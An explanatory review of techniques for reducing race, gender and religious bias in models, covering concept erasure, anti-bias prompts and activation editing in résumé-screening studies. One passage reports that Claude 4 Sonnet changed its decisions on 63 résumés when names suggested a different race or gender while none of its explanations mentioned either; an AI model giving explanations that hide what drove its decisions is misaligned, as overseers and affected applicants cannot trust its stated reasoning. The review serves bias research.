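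He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two groups have different shares of qualified people, equalizing their average scores in a linear model forces a trade-off. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and the model gives qualified people an average score of 10 and unqualified people 0, whatever their group. The groups' averages are then 8 and 4. To make them equal, the developer has to either treat equally qualified people from the two groups differently or give qualified and unqualified people the same average score, which makes the score useless as a linear guide to qualifications.

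A study by He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, not on text. After LEACE, linear classifiers could still detect the sensitive attribute among images with the same task label. Their version of LEACE equalizes the averages within each class. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE lost, without a large increase in leakage within classes.

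The evidence on race comes from tweets with Elazar and Goldberg's race labels. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of positive tweets that came from Black authors, while keeping the races equally common overall and the sentiments equally common overall.

| Share of positive tweets by Black authors | Sentiment accuracy, before and after INLP | Race gap in true positive rate, before and after |
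|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 19 → 16 points |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 29 → 22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 38 → 24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 45 → 15 |

INLP reduced both the gap and accuracy most when race and sentiment were closely linked. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from using race as a shortcut, since the original model became more accurate as the link grew stronger. But accuracy with INLP fell to 67%, well below the model's 76% when race did not help predict sentiment, so INLP probably removed useful information about sentiment too.

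Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that earlier nonlinear erasure methods left gender partly recoverable from the biographies. Their own method transforms the model's numbers in small steps, each of which reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence on gender while preserving information about the occupation.

Stronger erasure usually removes more of the representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a group from every possible classifier without damaging other information, unless the developer knows in detail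 how the data arose.

### Instructions to ignore identity

An employer using a commercial language model usually can't retrain it or change its internal numbers, but can tell it not to discriminate. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested such instructions on Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2023. They asked it for yes-or-no decisions in 70 situations, such as job offers, loans and visas, while varying the race, gender and age of the person the decision was about.

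The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of "yes" between a group and a baseline, a 60-year-old white man. If the baseline person has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means someone in the group has a 73% chance.

One of the most effective instructions told the model that the profile included personal details only because of a technical quirk, that the law forbade using them, and that it should decide as if the profile left them out. This reduced the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to a chance of 54% instead of 50%.

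A model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues checked how much the instruction changed the decisions. The correlation with the original decisions was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished between cases in much the same way. Its accuracy could not be measured because the questions had no correct answers. The researchers did not test religion.

### When the instructions fail

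In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt was more like a real hiring task. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the results below are averages over all four.

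With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by under 2 points for the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With details from Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points also appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only "yes" or "no".

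Asking those three models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The researchers ran the 10% test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted Meta's references to diversity, so those references didn't explain the pattern.

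An employer couldn't have found the problem by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models' internal numbers while the models processed each application. Like LEACE, their method relies on the difference between group averages, but it applies the change throughout a language model:

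1. Run the model on short texts about people of each group and average its internal numbers at each layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's and rescale the result. This gives a direction for race, and the same steps give one for gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along each direction.
4. When the model processes a new application, move its internal numbers to the midpoint along each direction, for every piece of text and at every layer.

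For a single direction, the last step is:

new numbers = old numbers − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the average position along the race direction is 6 for texts about white people and 2 for texts about Black people. The midpoint is 4, so the method changes a position of 5.5 or 1.5 to 4 and leaves differences in other directions alone. Setting every position to zero is simpler but badly damaged the Gemma 3 models in early tests, possibly because zero is far from the values that a model normally produces.

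The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. When the researchers replaced the names with membership in a college alumni group, models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit also greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction.

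Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check whether the edit made the models less capable. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. These figures suggest that the edit did little damage overall, but they don't measure whether the models still chose the best candidates.

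The results may not apply to every model or prompt. Nguyen and Tan (2025) erased race information from two smaller models and reduced bias by only about half. Their method also transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white people and men with women, and most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description. They also measured average gaps between groups, which can be close to zero even if a name still changes individual decisions.

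*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a later study, suggests that names can affect a model internally without changing its average decisions. It identified a direction in the model's activations associated with expertise, and shifting the activations along that direction changed hiring rates. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the internal signals that influenced them did. An audit of decisions alone would have missed this difference. The study doesn't show that the difference would cause a gap in hiring rates in another setting, but Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to check.

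Like masking, editing can take away a minority group's advantage. In the studies by Karvonen and Marks and by Gao and colleagues, most of the clear racial gaps favored Black candidates. Tamkin and colleagues leave open whether developers should correct such preferences, because the answer depends on wider disagreements about affirmative action.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives typical results for each method. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the sizes of the reductions can't be compared directly.

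| Method | What the developer needs | What it reduced | Accuracy cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-embedding penalty | Names during training | Race gap, from 12.0 to 8.0 points on income data and from 5.1 to 4.8 on biographies | 0.5 and 0.9 points | Has little effect on texts with many other clues |
| Name-swapped copies | Names from each group, and retraining | Average racial gap in name detection, from 4.4 to 1.9 points | Not measured for decisions about applicants | Leaves other clues in place; a similar approach did little for BERT |
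| Adversarial training | Group labels, and retraining | Accuracy in recovering race, from 64.5% to 56.0% | 2.7 points | A new classifier can recover information that the adversary missed |
| INLP on BERT | Group labels and access to internal numbers | Gender gap, from 18.4 to 9.5 points | 5.7 points | Nonlinear classifiers can still recover the group |
| LEACE on BERT | Group labels and access to internal numbers | Gender gap, from 19.8 to 8.4 points | 2.0 points | The gap returned to 15.8 points after retraining |
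| Anti-bias instructions | Control of the prompt | Discrimination score, to about 0.15 | Unknown | Gaps of up to 11 points appeared with realistic details |
| Editing directions | Example texts for each group and access to internal numbers | Gaps in interview rates, to less than 2.5 points | 0.1 to 3.7 points on MMLU | A similar method transferred poorly between prompts |

### Little evidence on religion

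None of the results in the table concern religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a 2026 survey which found that religious bias is studied less than other kinds. *MIRAGE* set out to test four kinds of anti-bias prompt on questions about Muslims and other groups, mostly by swapping the word "Muslim" rather than a name. But it describes the numbers in a central results table as "illustrative placeholders", so its conclusions can't yet be used as evidence.

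*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* reports Hemmatian and Varshney's finding that bias with Muslim names outlasted further training. Editing a model along a religion direction found using only the words "Muslim" and "Hindu" might also leave this bias in place. It would be safer to find the direction using names as well, such as Rafiqul and Subrata Mondal, and then check whether the edit also works for an applicant who volunteers at a mosque.

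The example texts would have to differ only in religion, or the direction could mix religion with nationality. One direction would also not be enough for more than two groups. For the six religions in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's Indian survey, LEACE would remove up to five directions. To estimate them, a developer would need enough examples of Jains and Sikhs as well as Hindus and Muslims.
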